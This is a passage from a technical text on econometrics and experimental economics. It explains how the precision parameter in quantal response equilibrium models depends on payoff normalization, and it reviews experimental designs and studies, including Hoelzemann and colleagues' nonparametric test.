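A normalization is harmless only if it fixes a scale that the model leaves free. Row has one free scale, so the analyst may make one choice from the table. Setting both $\lambda$ and the utility of a dollar to one would force $\lambda b$ to equal 2, but its estimate from the frequencies is 1. The two choices together therefore make a claim about behaviour that these data contradict. Column's scale is separate and needs its own convention, unless the analyst assumes a link between the players.

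Papers sometimes introduce such claims together with the normalization. Much can depend on these claims, as Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) show in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They let each player's utility be any increasing function of money and let the errors have almost any distribution, provided that the distribution stays the same from game to game. As in the ticket example, they get identification by holding a player's own payoffs fixed while the opponent's change. They still need to normalize the scale, which they do by setting one utility difference to 1.

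Three other common assumptions are testable in their setting: that utility equals money, that the errors are logistic, and that the typical error is zero. They strongly rejected the logistic shape using data from their own matching-pennies experiment. The estimated distribution had more very small and very large errors, and fewer moderate ones, than a logistic distribution would. The average error favoured the action at the top of the screen, a systematic bias that a model with zero-centred errors would miss. The test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the conventional assumptions and for 30% under the flexible version. A poor fit under "standard normalizations" may therefore come from these assumptions, which are testable restrictions rather than normalizations.

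### What a change of normalization leaves alone

In every line of the table, the ticket is worth nine times as much as the \$2, with both measured relative to getting nothing. Ratios of payoff differences like this one are the same under any choice of scale. The ratio of two raw utility levels is arbitrary, because adding a constant to both levels would change it.

All four normalizations also give the same log-likelihood and the same predicted play in the original game. They give the same forecast for a new game with the same prizes, such as a third treatment that changes Column's payoffs again, if Row's noise stays the same.

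The normalization affects predictions when an analyst applies an estimated $\lambda$ to a game with different stakes. Suppose an analyst estimates $\lambda=1$ per unit of payoff in Game A and wants to predict play in Game C, where payoffs are four times as large. If the analyst keeps the precision per unit, the prediction is again 74% for U and 13% for L. A second analyst scales payoffs so that the largest prize is 1, and so reports $\lambda=9$ for Game A. If this analyst rescales Game C in the same way and keeps $\lambda=9$, the rescaling removes the difference in stakes, and the prediction is 89% for U and 31% for L, the same as in Game A.

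Both analysts described Game A equally well, but they disagree about Game C because the first assumes that errors stay the same size in payoff units, and the second that errors grow in proportion to the prizes. Each analyst's convention about units now implies a theory of how people respond to stakes, and the Game A data cannot show which theory is right. Bierlaire warns more generally that failing to identify the scale parameter from the data "does not mean that it does not exist", which matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context.

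### Comparing precision across studies

The first step is to convert units. A $\lambda$ of 5.38 per dime is 53.8 per dollar and 0.538 per cent. Standard errors convert the same way, while an error rate $\mu=1/\lambda$ converts in the opposite direction. Turning the estimate into an amount of money often helps. At 5.38 per dime, the error in comparing two actions has a standard deviation of $1.81/5.38\approx0.34$ dimes, or about 3.4 cents, whichever unit the paper used.

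The value of a dollar also depends on the year. The Ochs estimate of 1.85 per penny is 185 per dollar, but these are 1982 dollars, and a dollar in a recent experiment buys much less.

If the studies estimate risk aversion, converting the currency is not enough, because $r$ also changes the scale of utility. Goeree and colleagues estimated $r=0.44$ and an error rate of 0.150 for their own game, which is a precision of 6.67 when the range of utility from worst prize to best is one unit. If they had left utility as $x^{0.56}$, the range would have been about 23.8 units and the same behaviour would have given a precision of 0.28.

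They fitted the same kind of model to two earlier sets of matching-pennies games, with these results.

| Experiment | Risk aversion $r$ | Error rate $\mu$ (standard error) | Precision $1/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, three games | 0.42 | 0.010 (0.003) | 100 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, four games | 0.43 | 0.042 (0.004) | 24 |
| Goeree and colleagues, one game | 0.44 | 0.150 (0.060) | 6.7 |

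The estimates of risk aversion, which have no payoff unit, are nearly identical, but the precisions differ by a factor of 15. Some of this difference is sampling error, since the error rate in the last row is less than two standard errors above that in the middle row. The gap between the first two rows is far too large to be sampling error. When utility runs from 0 to 1 in each experiment, one unit is the distance between that experiment's worst and best outcomes, and these distances may not matter equally to the subjects. The estimates therefore do not establish that Ochs's subjects were four times as careful. A common range lets us compare the precisions as errors relative to the prizes on offer, but not as measures of care.

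Even with the same data and units, different estimation methods can give very different values of $\lambda$. Bland and Turocy give an extreme case from the last four rounds of the Ochs game, in which Row played U 45.5% of the time and Column played L 28.5% of the time. The full equilibrium method estimates $\lambda$ as infinite, meaning exact Nash play, while the shortcut based on observed frequencies estimates it as zero, meaning uniformly random play. Column mostly played R, but L is the best response when Row plays U less than half the time. The shortcut therefore treats Column's play as a large mistake, although the frequencies are not far from the Nash equilibrium of 50% U and 20% L.

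Bland and Turocy also caution that a higher $\lambda$ means "more precise" only along a single game's path of equilibria. Points on the paths of different games cannot be ranked against each other.

### Comparing payoffs and precision across people

Suppose a second person plays Row's part in the ticket example and has $\lambda a=4.5$ and $\lambda b=0.5$, half the first person's values. If we set the noise to one, the ticket appears to be worth half as much to the second person. If we instead set a dollar to one, both people value the ticket at \$18, and the second has a precision of 0.25 per dollar instead of 0.5. Either description could be true, so the whole difference between the two people could be in their payoffs or in their precision.

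Discrete-choice researchers call differences of this kind "scale heterogeneity", and many have tried to measure them separately from differences in taste. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that this goal is misguided. They consider people choosing household appliances, some of which come with a rebate or attractive financing. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to financing, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in noise raise it, since a person with little noise has large coefficients on everything. An estimated correlation of 0.3 combines all three effects, and the researcher cannot tell from the choices how much comes from each.

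Some popular models allow correlation only through a single "scale" parameter. Hess and Train point out that this parameter absorbs any correlation that exists, so a statistically significant estimate does not show that people differ in how noisily they choose. The same caution applies to a published distribution of individual precisions from a laboratory game, since subjects also differ in how much they want the money.

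In models of a whole population, the analyst also has to choose a distribution for the coefficients. Dividing by the noise rather than by the coefficient on money makes no difference to the fit for one person, but it can across people. If the coefficient on the ticket is normally distributed and the one on money is lognormal, their ratio, which is the ticket's value in dollars, has a strange distribution with large tails. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, found that models with convenient distributions on the utility coefficients fitted their data better but implied less reasonable dollar values. They note that either form can in principle represent any compatible pair of distributions, but assuming a normal distribution for utility coefficients conflicts with assuming one for dollar values.

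### Blind Inverse Game Theory

In Blind Inverse Game Theory, Virk and colleagues apply the length normalization to games with many actions. They aim to recover the temperature $\tau$ and the feature weights $\theta$ of a zero-sum game from the system $X\theta=\tau y$. Each equation compares one of a player's actions with that player's reference action. The entry in $y$ is the log odds of the action relative to the reference, and the row of $X$ is the difference in their features, averaged using the opponent's choice frequencies. The feature differences have the opposite sign for the second player because the game is zero-sum.

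Virk and colleagues assume that the length of $\theta$ is a known number $C$. They prove that the choice probabilities then determine $\theta$ and $\tau$ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold. One is the rank condition, which requires the columns of $X$ to be linearly independent. If they are not, some change in the weights has no effect on behaviour, and several combinations of weights and temperature fit equally well even with the length fixed. For this case they construct a confidence set that covers all of these combinations, given an upper limit on the temperature.

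The non-uniformity condition requires that the players do not choose all their actions equally often, so that $y$ is not zero. If $y$ is zero and the rank condition holds, the only solution is $\theta=0$, which cannot have length $C$.

The estimator, normalized least squares, has four steps.

1. Estimate both players' choice probabilities by their observed frequencies.
2. Use these frequencies to compute $\hat X$ and $\hat y$.
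3. Regress $\hat y$ on $\hat X$ by ordinary least squares, which gives $\hat\theta_{LS}=(\hat X^\top\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^\top\hat y$, an estimate of $\theta/\tau$.
4. Set $\hat\tau=C/\lVert\hat\theta_{LS}\rVert$ and $\hat\theta=\hat\tau\,\hat\theta_{LS}$.

The first three steps use the choices to estimate the ratio of payoffs to temperature. The fourth step separates the two, and the only new information it uses is the assumed value of $C$. The ticket game is not zero-sum, but the arithmetic is the same. Least squares estimates the ratio as $(9,1)$, which has length 9.06. The temperature is $C$ divided by this length, so it is 0.11 if the analyst assumes $C=1$ and 1.10 if the analyst assumes $C=10$, and the choices do not favour either value.

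Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\tau$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observed rounds, so four times as much data halves them. The proof assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability, because the log odds of very rare actions are unstable. In simulated games with ten actions per player and five features, the errors fell at close to the predicted rate, as $N^{-0.49}$ for the payoffs and $N^{-0.48}$ for the temperature.

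However, these guarantees assume that $C$ is correct. When it is wrong, the estimated temperature settles on

$$\tau\times\frac{C_{\text{assumed}}}{C_{\text{true}}},$$

and more data only bring it closer to that wrong number. The paper tests this in a simulated game with 20 actions per player, eight features, a true length of 5 and a true temperature of 2. The assumed length was off by factors from 0.1 to 10, that is, anywhere from 0.5 to 50. The direction of $\theta$, meaning the relative weights of the features, stayed accurate throughout. The estimated temperature moved in proportion to the assumed length, which takes it from about 0.2 to about 20. Virk and colleagues describe the method as highly robust to a wrong $C$. That is a fair description of the relative payoffs, but not of the temperature.

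Another experiment in the paper compares the method with one that assumes a value for the temperature. The true temperature is 2, the true length is 1, and each estimate uses 10,000 observations.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Average error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind method | Length 1 (correct) | 0.124 |
| Known-temperature method | Temperature 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Known-temperature method | Temperature 1 | 0.503 |
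| Known-temperature method | Temperature 4 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues take this as evidence that their method needs no prior knowledge of the temperature, but it does need the length of the payoff vector, and here it had the correct one. The errors in the last two rows come almost entirely from scale. Halving the temperature halves the estimated payoff vector, which puts it about 0.5 away from a true vector of length 1, and doubling the temperature puts it about 1 away. The blind method would make the same errors if it were given a length of 0.5 or 2. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where each method has one correct piece of outside information and the two methods perform about equally well.

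The known-temperature method comes from *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, and the blind method started from an earlier version of that paper. Both use the same equations, but the known-temperature method divides the log odds by a known precision before running the regression. The regression then estimates the length of $\theta$, and the proof needs only the rank condition. The method also handles uniform play, because $\theta=0$ is an acceptable answer when the length is not fixed in advance.

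The choice between the two methods depends on which number the analyst can justify. An analyst who has measured precision for similar players in the same payoff units can use the known-temperature method, and one who knows the overall size of the payoffs can use the blind method. An analyst who knows neither can still report the relative weights, but should leave out the temperature.

Virk and colleagues extend their method to Markov games, in which players move through a series of states and their actions affect future opportunities. There the normalization fixes the length of the weights that determine the players' long-run values, which include both immediate and expected future payoffs. The method first recovers those values and the temperature, then subtracts the expected future payoffs to get the immediate rewards. An error in the assumed length therefore multiplies the rewards and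 the temperature by the same factor. This length is also harder to know in advance, because long-run values depend on how the game unfolds as well as on what each outcome is worth.

### Checking a reported estimate

Interpreting a published $\lambda$ requires knowing the payoff unit and the normalization. The unit may be dollars, points, lottery tickets or a utility range. If it is points, the experimental instructions should give the exchange rate. Software can obscure the unit because it often rescales variables to help the optimizer converge. If the program divided payoffs by their standard deviation, $\lambda$ is a precision per standard deviation of payoffs until someone converts it back. A paper that estimates payoffs as well as precision must also fix a scale, which may be stated in a footnote or set by a prior distribution.

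A reader with access to the data can check the estimation by multiplying all the payoffs by ten and running it again. In a logit model with known payoffs and linear utility, $\lambda$ should fall to a tenth of its old value, while the fitted probabilities and the log-likelihood stay the same. With utility $x^{0.56}$, multiplying the prizes by ten multiplies utility by 3.63, so $\lambda$ should fall by that factor. If utilities are normalized to run from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ should not change. If $\lambda$ behaves differently, the likely causes are a search range that excludes the right value, a prior on $\lambda$ chosen for the old units, or an optimizer that stopped too early.

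If the model estimates both precision and payoff scale, a plot of the log-likelihood over the two parameters, with logarithmic axes, can show whether the data separate them. If the data cannot, the likelihood has a straight ridge that slopes down at 45 degrees, and an optimizer started from several places will stop at several points on it. For a Bayesian estimate, it helps to plot the prior and posterior together along the ridge, because they will have the same shape if the data add nothing.

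A single clear peak means that something has fixed the scale, either real information, such as a known change in payoffs between treatments, or a convention. One can tell which by doubling the assumed length, or whatever other constant the model uses to set the scale, and refitting the model. If the estimated temperature doubles and the fit does not change, the constant rather than the choices determined the temperature.

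## Designing payoff changes that pin down precision

Experimenters can separate precision from payoff scale with data instead of a convention by adding a known sum of money to one action's payoff between treatments. The analyst can then measure the unknown payoffs against the money. Multiplying all the payoffs by a known factor does not separate precision from scale.

### Adding money and multiplying payoffs

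Suppose a person with no opponent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first action is worth $v$ more than the second, and the analyst knows neither $v$ nor $\lambda$. The person picks the first action 62.2% of the time, so the log odds, which equal $\lambda v$, are 0.5.

If the experimenter multiplies both payoffs by a known factor $s$, the log odds become $\lambda s v$. They should be 1.0 when $s=2$ and 2.0 when $s=4$. The analyst could have predicted both numbers from the first treatment without knowing $\lambda$ or $v$, so observing them does not help separate the two.

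Suppose instead that the experimenter pays $m$ dollars on top of whatever the first action already yields. The log odds are now $\lambda(v+m)$. If they equal $\ell_0$ with a bonus of $m_0$ and $\ell_1$ with a bonus of $m_1$, subtracting one equation from the other removes $v$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\ell_1-\ell_0}{m_1-m_0},\qquad v=\frac{\ell_0}{\lambda}-m_0.$$

Suppose a \$1 bonus for the first action raises the frequency with which a person chooses it from 62.2% to 71.1%. The log odds then rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so $\lambda=0.4$ per dollar. Before the bonus, the first action was therefore worth $v=0.5/0.4=1.25$ dollars more than the second.

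Two treatments give exactly as many equations as unknowns, so a third is needed to test the model. With a bonus of \$2, the log odds should be 1.3 and the frequency 78.6%. If the observed frequency is clearly different, the effect of money is not linear or the errors have changed.

The size of the bonus affects how precisely $\lambda$ can be estimated. With 1,000 choices in each treatment, the standard error of $\lambda$ is about 24% of its value with a \$1 bonus. A \$5 bonus cuts that to about 7% because it moves behaviour much further. At \$10 the standard error rises again to about 8%, because the person then picks the first action 99% of the time and the analyst sees too few exceptions. Experimenters can also attach the bonus to the less attractive action. In the example, choices would split evenly when the second action carries a bonus of \$1.25. They can use this point to find $v$ without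 the logit formula, as long as the typical error is zero, but to find $\lambda$ they still need to see how fast choices change around it.

Doubling every dollar prize doubles a subject's payoffs only if the subject cares about nothing but dollars. Suppose the subject also has a liking for the first action worth $b$ dollars, which does not change when the prizes are multiplied by $s$. The log odds are then $\lambda(b+sm)$, where $m$ is the first action's advantage in money at the original prizes. This has the same form as the bonus equation, so the analyst can recover both $\lambda$ and $b$ by varying $s$. If $s$ multiplies $b$ as well, the log odds are $\lambda s(b+m)$, and the analyst can recover only the product $\lambda(b+m)$, even though $m$ is known.

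### When the opponent's play moves too

In a game, a bonus for one player changes the other player's behaviour as well. Go back to the game from the last section in which Row could win a theatre ticket, but replace the \$2 prize with a paperback. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of the ticket and the paperback in dollars, and let $m$ be a bonus that Row receives for playing U, whatever Column does. Row's log odds are

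$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda a\,q-\lambda b\,(1-q)+\lambda m.$$

The two earlier treatments, which changed only Column's payoffs, gave $\lambda a=9$ and $\lambda b=1$, but not $\lambda$ per dollar, because the prizes are no longer money. The experimenter runs a third treatment that keeps Column's original payoffs and pays Row a \$2 bonus for playing U. Row's frequency of U rises from 89.4% to 94.8%, which raises the log odds from 2.13 to 2.90.

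An analyst who treats this as a single-person choice would divide the increase of 0.77 by \$2 and report $\lambda=0.385$. But Column anticipates that Row will play U more often, and reduces L from 31.3% to 29.0%. That makes U less attractive and hides part of the bonus's effect. With Column's new frequency in the equation,

$$2.90=9(0.290)-1(0.710)+2\lambda,$$

which gives $\lambda=0.5$. The ticket is worth \$18 and the paperback \$2. The analyst who ignored Column would have valued the ticket at about \$23.

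The calculation needs three treatments because it has three unknowns, and it works only if $q$ and $m$ vary separately, which can be hard to arrange. Haile and colleagues note that raising an action's payoffs can change the opponent's play so much that the action's expected payoff falls. They also note that in some games, changing the payoff table may not change expected payoffs enough.

One solution is to stop the opponent from reacting. Haile and colleagues consider games in which the opponent's payoffs do not depend on what anyone else does. Such an opponent still makes errors but has no reason to respond to the player under study, so $q$ stays the same in every treatment. A computer that plays L with an announced probability would also keep $q$ fixed. Both designs are somewhat less realistic, since the player under study no longer faces a strategic opponent.

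Paying the bonus for U in every column of the table also helps, because the bonus then enters as $\lambda m$ whatever Row believes. If Row received it only when Column played L, the last term would be $\lambda mq$, and Row's reaction would depend on how likely Row thought L was. Row's beliefs still affect the value of the two prizes, and the equation assumes that these beliefs match Column's observed frequencies. Bland and Turocy documented the weaknesses of this shortcut. Solving for the equilibrium of all three treatments avoids it, but makes the estimate depend on the model of Column's errors too.

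### What multiplying known payoffs can test

Multiplicative variation can instead test whether $\lambda$ is the same at different payoff scales. If the analyst knows the payoffs in money and treats money as utility, then an advantage of $d$ dollars multiplied by $s$ gives log odds of $\lambda sd$, so each treatment yields its own estimate of $\lambda$ to compare with the others.

Suppose a subject chooses an action worth \$1 more than the alternative 73% of the time, which implies a precision of 1 per dollar. If the experimenter multiplies the stakes by four, the same precision predicts 98%. If the subject chooses the better action only 88% of the time at the higher stakes, the estimate there is 0.5 per dollar, and a single $\lambda$ does not fit both stake levels. Games A and C allow the same comparison once the analyst accounts for both players' behaviour. To test the difference formally,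 the analyst fits the model with one $\lambda$ and again with a separate $\lambda$ for each stake level. If one $\lambda$ is correct, twice the difference in log-likelihood has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

A rejection could mean that the subject's errors grew or that the extra money added less utility than its face value, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Researchers have often skipped the test. According to Haile and colleagues, papers that examine logit QRE in several treatments typically estimate a new $\lambda$ for each. Separate estimates show how well the model can fit each treatment, but not whether $\lambda$ measures anything stable enough to carry over between treatments.

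### Why the errors must stay the same

Every comparison between treatments so far has relied on the invariance assumption that the distribution of a player's errors does not depend on the game's payoffs. In a logit model, this means $\lambda$ stays the same when the payoffs change.

Without this assumption, the bonus calculation cannot pin down $\lambda$. Suppose that adding the \$1 bonus multiplies the size of the person's errors by $k$, perhaps because a more lucrative choice is also more distracting. The log odds with the bonus are then $\lambda(v+1)/k$. Since $\lambda v=0.5$ and the observed log odds are 0.9, $k=(\lambda+0.5)/0.9$, and all of the following cases fit the two frequencies equally well.

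| Change in error size ($k$) | $\lambda$ without the bonus, per dollar | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.3 | \$1.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.4 | \$1.25 |
| 1.11 | 0.5 | \$1.00 |
| 1.67 | 1.0 | \$0.50 |

Nobody would notice an 11% increase in error size from the choices, but it raises the true precision by a quarter relative to the estimate. Adding more bonuses doesn't solve the problem if the error size can change with each bonus.

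Haile and colleagues think the assumption may be strong if people's errors depend on the stakes, though it is not obvious whether they do. One attraction of QRE is that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer than those that lose less. If errors grew in proportion to the payoff differences, that feature would disappear.

They also propose a weaker and, they think, more plausible assumption: a player's errors stay the same when only the opponent's payoffs change. Row's own prizes are then identical in every treatment, so Row has no obvious reason to be more or less careful. In the ticket game, this assumption is enough to show that the ticket is worth nine times as much as the paperback, because those two treatments changed only Column's payoffs. Estimating the precision per dollar requires the full assumption, because it relies on the bonus, which changed Row's own payoffs.

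### What a single game can show

With known payoffs and a logit rule, one game is enough to estimate $\lambda$, but much of the information comes from the logit rule. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can reproduce any pattern of play in a single game if the errors may be either correlated or differently distributed across actions.

The correlated case is more surprising because each error looks ordinary by itself. Suppose a player's first action pays 1 less than the second, and the error on the second action is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The error on the first action equals the second's error plus 2, minus 20 if that sum exceeds 10. Both errors then have the same distribution, with mean zero. But the first error is 2 higher than the second 90% of the time and 18 lower the rest of the time, so the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Changing the shift and the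 range can produce any other frequency.

A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the analyst has reason to restrict the errors. Haile and colleagues add that if the payoffs are unknown, play in that game contains no information about them. Observing more games doesn't help by itself, since the errors could be different in each one. The analyst has to limit how the errors can change from game to game, usually by assuming invariance.

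Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 introduction, replied that this criticism is irrelevant to how researchers use the model. Almost all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors, which implies that a player with two actions chooses the better one at least half the time. In Game A, that limits the equilibria to the rectangle described earlier, which covers a fifth of all possible outcomes. A logit rule with a common precision narrows them to a single curve, and using one model for several treatments restricts them further.

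Haile and colleagues had already accepted that such errors restrict play, but argued that how much they do so depends on the game. In a three-by-three game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, for example, logit players almost never use one of the three actions unless the noise is very large. The model can then match nearly any division between the other two, as long as the Nash action is more common. A good fit in that game is therefore very weak evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues advise simulating the range of outcomes the model allows in a given game before judging its fit.

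Both sides have a point about whether data could contradict QRE. But the reply does not help separate precision from payoffs, because independent and identically distributed errors can be of any size. The assumption of identical errors may also be false, and comparisons across games can test it.

### Tracing out the errors with the opponent's payoffs

Hoelzemann and colleagues used such comparisons to estimate both the utility of money and the distribution of errors without assuming a formula for either. Their figures here come from the 2024 working paper. The study has since appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* (2026), according to RePEc's listing for Erhao Xie. Their experiment used this game, with payoffs in euros.

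| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | $m_1$, 8 | 8, 16 |
| **D** | 8, $m_2$ | 16, 8 |

Let $u$ be Row's utility of money, with $u(8)=0$. U's expected advantage over D is $u(m_1)q-u(16)(1-q)$. Row plays U whenever the error on D minus the error on U is below this advantage. If $F$ is the distribution function of that difference, then $p$ equals $F$ evaluated at the advantage, and inverting $F$ gives

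$$F^{-1}(p)=-u(16)+\left[u(m_1)+u(16)\right]q.$$

If $m_1$ stays fixed and only Column's prize, $m_2$, changes, Column's behaviour shifts $q$ but the utilities on the right-hand side stay the same, so U's advantage is a straight line in $q$. Each game supplies one value of $q$, which shows where on the line U's advantage lies, and one value of $p$, which shows how often the error fell below that advantage. As $q$ varies across games, these pairs trace out $F$ point by point, and the analyst needs to know only the line's intercept and slope.

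When $m_1=16$, a normalization supplies them. Row's payoffs against L are then the mirror image of those against R, so the advantage is $u(16)(2q-1)$. Set $u(16)=1$. Suppose Column plays L 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in three games with different values of $m_2$, and Row plays U 25%, 53% and 80% of the time in those games. The advantages are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so 25% of the errors lie below −0.4, 53% below 0 and 80% below 0.4. Row should be indifferent on average when the advantage is zero, so playing U 53% of the time there indicates a slight bias towards U. With enough games, the analyst can draw the cumulative distribution of the errors over the range of Row's advantage and read off their size.

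The size of the errors is still measured in units of $u(16)$, the utility difference between €16 and €8. If the analyst had set $u(16)=2$ instead of 1, every advantage and every error would have doubled. Changing the opponent's payoffs therefore identifies the shape of the error distribution and its size relative to that utility difference, but not its absolute size. To express the errors in euros, the analyst must also know how utility relates to money.

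The experimenter can repeat the exercise with another value of $m_1$. Under invariance, both runs must produce the same $F$ wherever their ranges overlap. If they don't, the player is not quantal responding with stable errors. This tests QRE without assuming linear utility or logistic errors. Hoelzemann and colleagues also extend the method to the weaker form of invariance, in which a player's errors depend on the player's own payoffs but not on the opponent's.

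#### The experiment

The experiment took place at the University of Vienna in December 2022 with 100 participants, half in each role. Both $m_1$ and $m_2$ could take any of 20 values from 10 to 48, giving 400 payoff pairs. Each session had 20 participants in two groups, and each group played 200 games, so a session covered all 400 pairs. Participants kept the same role throughout, but the computer rematched them at random after each game. They received their earnings from one randomly chosen game plus a €5 show-up fee, for an average total of about €19.

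The method requires that the opponent's payoffs affect a player's choices, and they did. An extra euro on Row's own prize raised the log odds of U by 0.027, and an extra euro on Column's prize raised them by 0.028. Under Nash equilibrium, only the second effect would occur. An extra euro on Column's own prize raised the log odds of L by 0.052, and an extra euro on Row's prize lowered them by 0.050.

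To estimate the model, Hoelzemann and colleagues approximated the utility function by a polynomial and the error distribution by a mixture of two normal distributions. They tested QRE by allowing behaviour to depart from it in about half of the games, those with middling payoffs, and checking whether the fit improved by more than would be expected by chance.

#### How often the test is wrong

Before the test was used on people, it was tried on simulated players who were in a QRE, with a curved utility function and non-logistic errors. A test at the 5% level should reject QRE for such players about 5% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates over 1,000 simulated datasets for symmetric and asymmetric error distributions.

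| Choices per role | What the analyst assumes | Symmetric errors | Asymmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | True utility and true errors | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 200 | Neither: both flexible | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| 200 | Linear utility, true errors | 35.7% | 17.9% |
| 200 | True utility, logistic errors | 7.5% | 52.4% |
| 2,000 | True utility and true errors | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2,000 | Neither: both flexible | 6.7% | 7.7% |
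| 2,000 | Linear utility, true errors | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| 2,000 | True utility, logistic errors | 33.2% | 100.0% |

With 2,000 choices, the flexible test rejects a true QRE close to the intended 5% of the time, while a single wrong assumption can lead the analyst to reject it almost every time. More data make these false rejections more likely, because the effect of the wrong assumption becomes easier to detect.

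The flexible test must also reject QRE when players are not in one. To check this, the simulations used level-$k$ players, who respond to a simplified model of the opponent instead of the opponent's actual behaviour. A level-1 player, for instance, assumes that the opponent chooses at random. With 2,000 choices per role, the test rejected QRE in at least 98% of these datasets. With 200, it rejected QRE in 26% to 100% of them, depending on the players' level and the shape of the errors.

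#### What the participants did

Hoelzemann and colleagues obtained the rejection rates mentioned earlier by testing each participant's 200 choices separately. The rate was 70% of participants with linear utility and logistic errors, and 30% when both assumptions were relaxed. Relaxing only one gave about 50%.

Some of the remaining 30% may have been rejected wrongly. In simulations with 200 choices per player, the individual test rejected between 8% and 13% of players who responded correctly to their opponents. Since this is well below 30%, a minority of participants probably behaved in a way that the model cannot explain, even with flexible utility and errors. The simulations also suggest that the low rejection rate is not simply due to a weak test, since the test rejected at least 94% of players who misjudged their opponents. However, the simulated tests used the opponent's true choice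 probabilities, which the experimenters could only estimate.

When they pooled all the participants, they rejected QRE under every set of assumptions. The test statistic was 246 with linear utility and logistic errors, 182 with flexible utility alone, 95 with flexible errors alone and 94 with both. Flexible errors alone produced nearly all of the improvement. With them, the model achieved over 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random choice. QRE was rejected despite this good fit because, with 10,000 choices in each role, the test can detect even small departures.

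The flexible estimate's rejection of a logistic error distribution in the pooled data is compatible with logit behaviour by each individual, but not with a single $\lambda$ for everyone. If every participant followed a logit rule but with a different precision, the pooled data would have more very small and more very large errors than a logistic distribution with the same variance, which is what the estimate showed.

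The bias towards the action at the top of the screen was worth about €3 and was highly statistically significant. Independent and identically distributed errors cannot produce it, because the difference between two such errors is always symmetric around zero. The i.i.d. assumption, on which Goeree and colleagues based their reply, therefore fails in this experiment, though the bias is modest next to prizes of up to €48.

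Hoelzemann and colleagues also report a logit precision of about 7.5 when utility runs from 0 at €8 to 1 at €48. They call this consistent with the 6.67 that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found under the same normalization in their study of risk aversion in matching pennies games. As before, the estimates are similar in the size of errors relative to the range of prizes, not in the size of errors in money. If utility is proportional to money, a precision of 7.5 means errors with a standard deviation of about €9.70.

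### What other designs take as known

Two related methods also compare behaviour across games, but each assumes something that Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate. Melo and colleagues assume a known utility function and leave the error distribution free. They also assume invariance, which they think is more likely to hold in a controlled laboratory than in the field.

With three or more actions, their test uses a condition called cyclic monotonicity. For two games, it says that

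$$\sum_j(\text{change in action } j\text{'s expected payoff})\times(\text{change in its probability})\ge 0.$$

Roughly, probability must move towards the actions that have become relatively more attractive. The analyst calculates expected payoffs from opponents' observed play, so it doesn't matter that they behave differently between games. Longer sequences of games give further inequalities.

Their 96 subjects played up to four three-by-three games that differed only in Row's payoffs. From the first game to the fourth, the expected payoffs of Row's three actions changed by +1.65, +3.24 and −0.02, and their choice frequencies changed by +20.0, −12.9 and −7.1 percentage points. Multiplying each payoff change by the matching frequency change, expressed as a proportion, and adding the products gives −0.09, a violation if sampling error is ignored. Row players chose the second action less often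 even though its expected payoff had risen most. In the fourth game they chose it 22% of the time and the first action 47%, although the second paid more on average, 19.7 against 17.8.

The four games yield 40 inequalities, 20 for each role. Column's payoffs were the same in every game, so Column's inequalities require only the weaker form of invariance, while Row's require the full assumption. A rejection could also mean that subjects were not risk neutral or that they switched between equilibria. Passing the test gives no information about precision. *Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) develops nonparametric tests for another setting, two-action games in which players differ in their private information.

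*Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) takes the opposite approach. It assumes a known error distribution but leaves the utility of money free and does not require players to have correct beliefs about one another. It shows that an analyst can test whether a player's beliefs are correct if the other players' payoffs vary while that player's own stay the same.

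The straight-line equation above explains why. An analyst who knows $F$ can convert each frequency of U into a utility advantage. With Row's own payoffs fixed, that advantage is a linear function of Row's *belief* about Column. If Row's beliefs are correct, it must also be a linear function of Column's actual frequency, and the analyst can test this linearity with three or more games.

A player with incorrect beliefs can still produce a straight line, though. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated a player who always underestimates the opponent's probability by 20 percentage points. This shifts the line without bending it, so the player passes an earlier test by Xie based on such comparisons. The flexible QRE test can detect the error because it also uses the size of the prizes, for instance that Row's payoffs are mirror images when $m_1=16$.

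Wrong beliefs can also distort the estimate of precision. Suppose Row's belief about Column moves only half as far as Column's actual frequency does. Row's log odds will then change half as much as the model predicts, and an analyst who assumes correct beliefs will estimate half the true $\lambda$ from those changes. Row may still be choosing quite precisely, but based on an outdated view of Column.

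| Study | Utility of money | Error distribution | Beliefs about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Known | Estimated by neither formula nor data; any invariant shape allowed | Correct |
| Aguirregabiria and Xie | Free | Known | Free |
| Hoelzemann and colleagues | Free | Free, estimated from the data | Correct |

Only Hoelzemann and colleagues' design yields an estimate of the error size, and it requires correct beliefs to do so. Melo and colleagues asked subjects at intervals how likely each of the opponent's actions was, so an analyst can calculate expected payoffs from stated beliefs instead of observed play. Adding such questions to a design that varies the opponent's payoffs would help show whether a player with low estimated precision chooses carelessly or has misjudged the opponent.

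## What happened when experimenters raised the stakes

If precision is a stable trait measured per unit of money, quadrupling every payoff in a game should change how people play and leave the fitted $\lambda$ unchanged. If people ignore the stakes, their play should stay the same and the fitted $\lambda$ should fall to a quarter of its original value. Most results for human players lie between these outcomes, much closer to the second.

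### Quadrupling the payoffs of Game A

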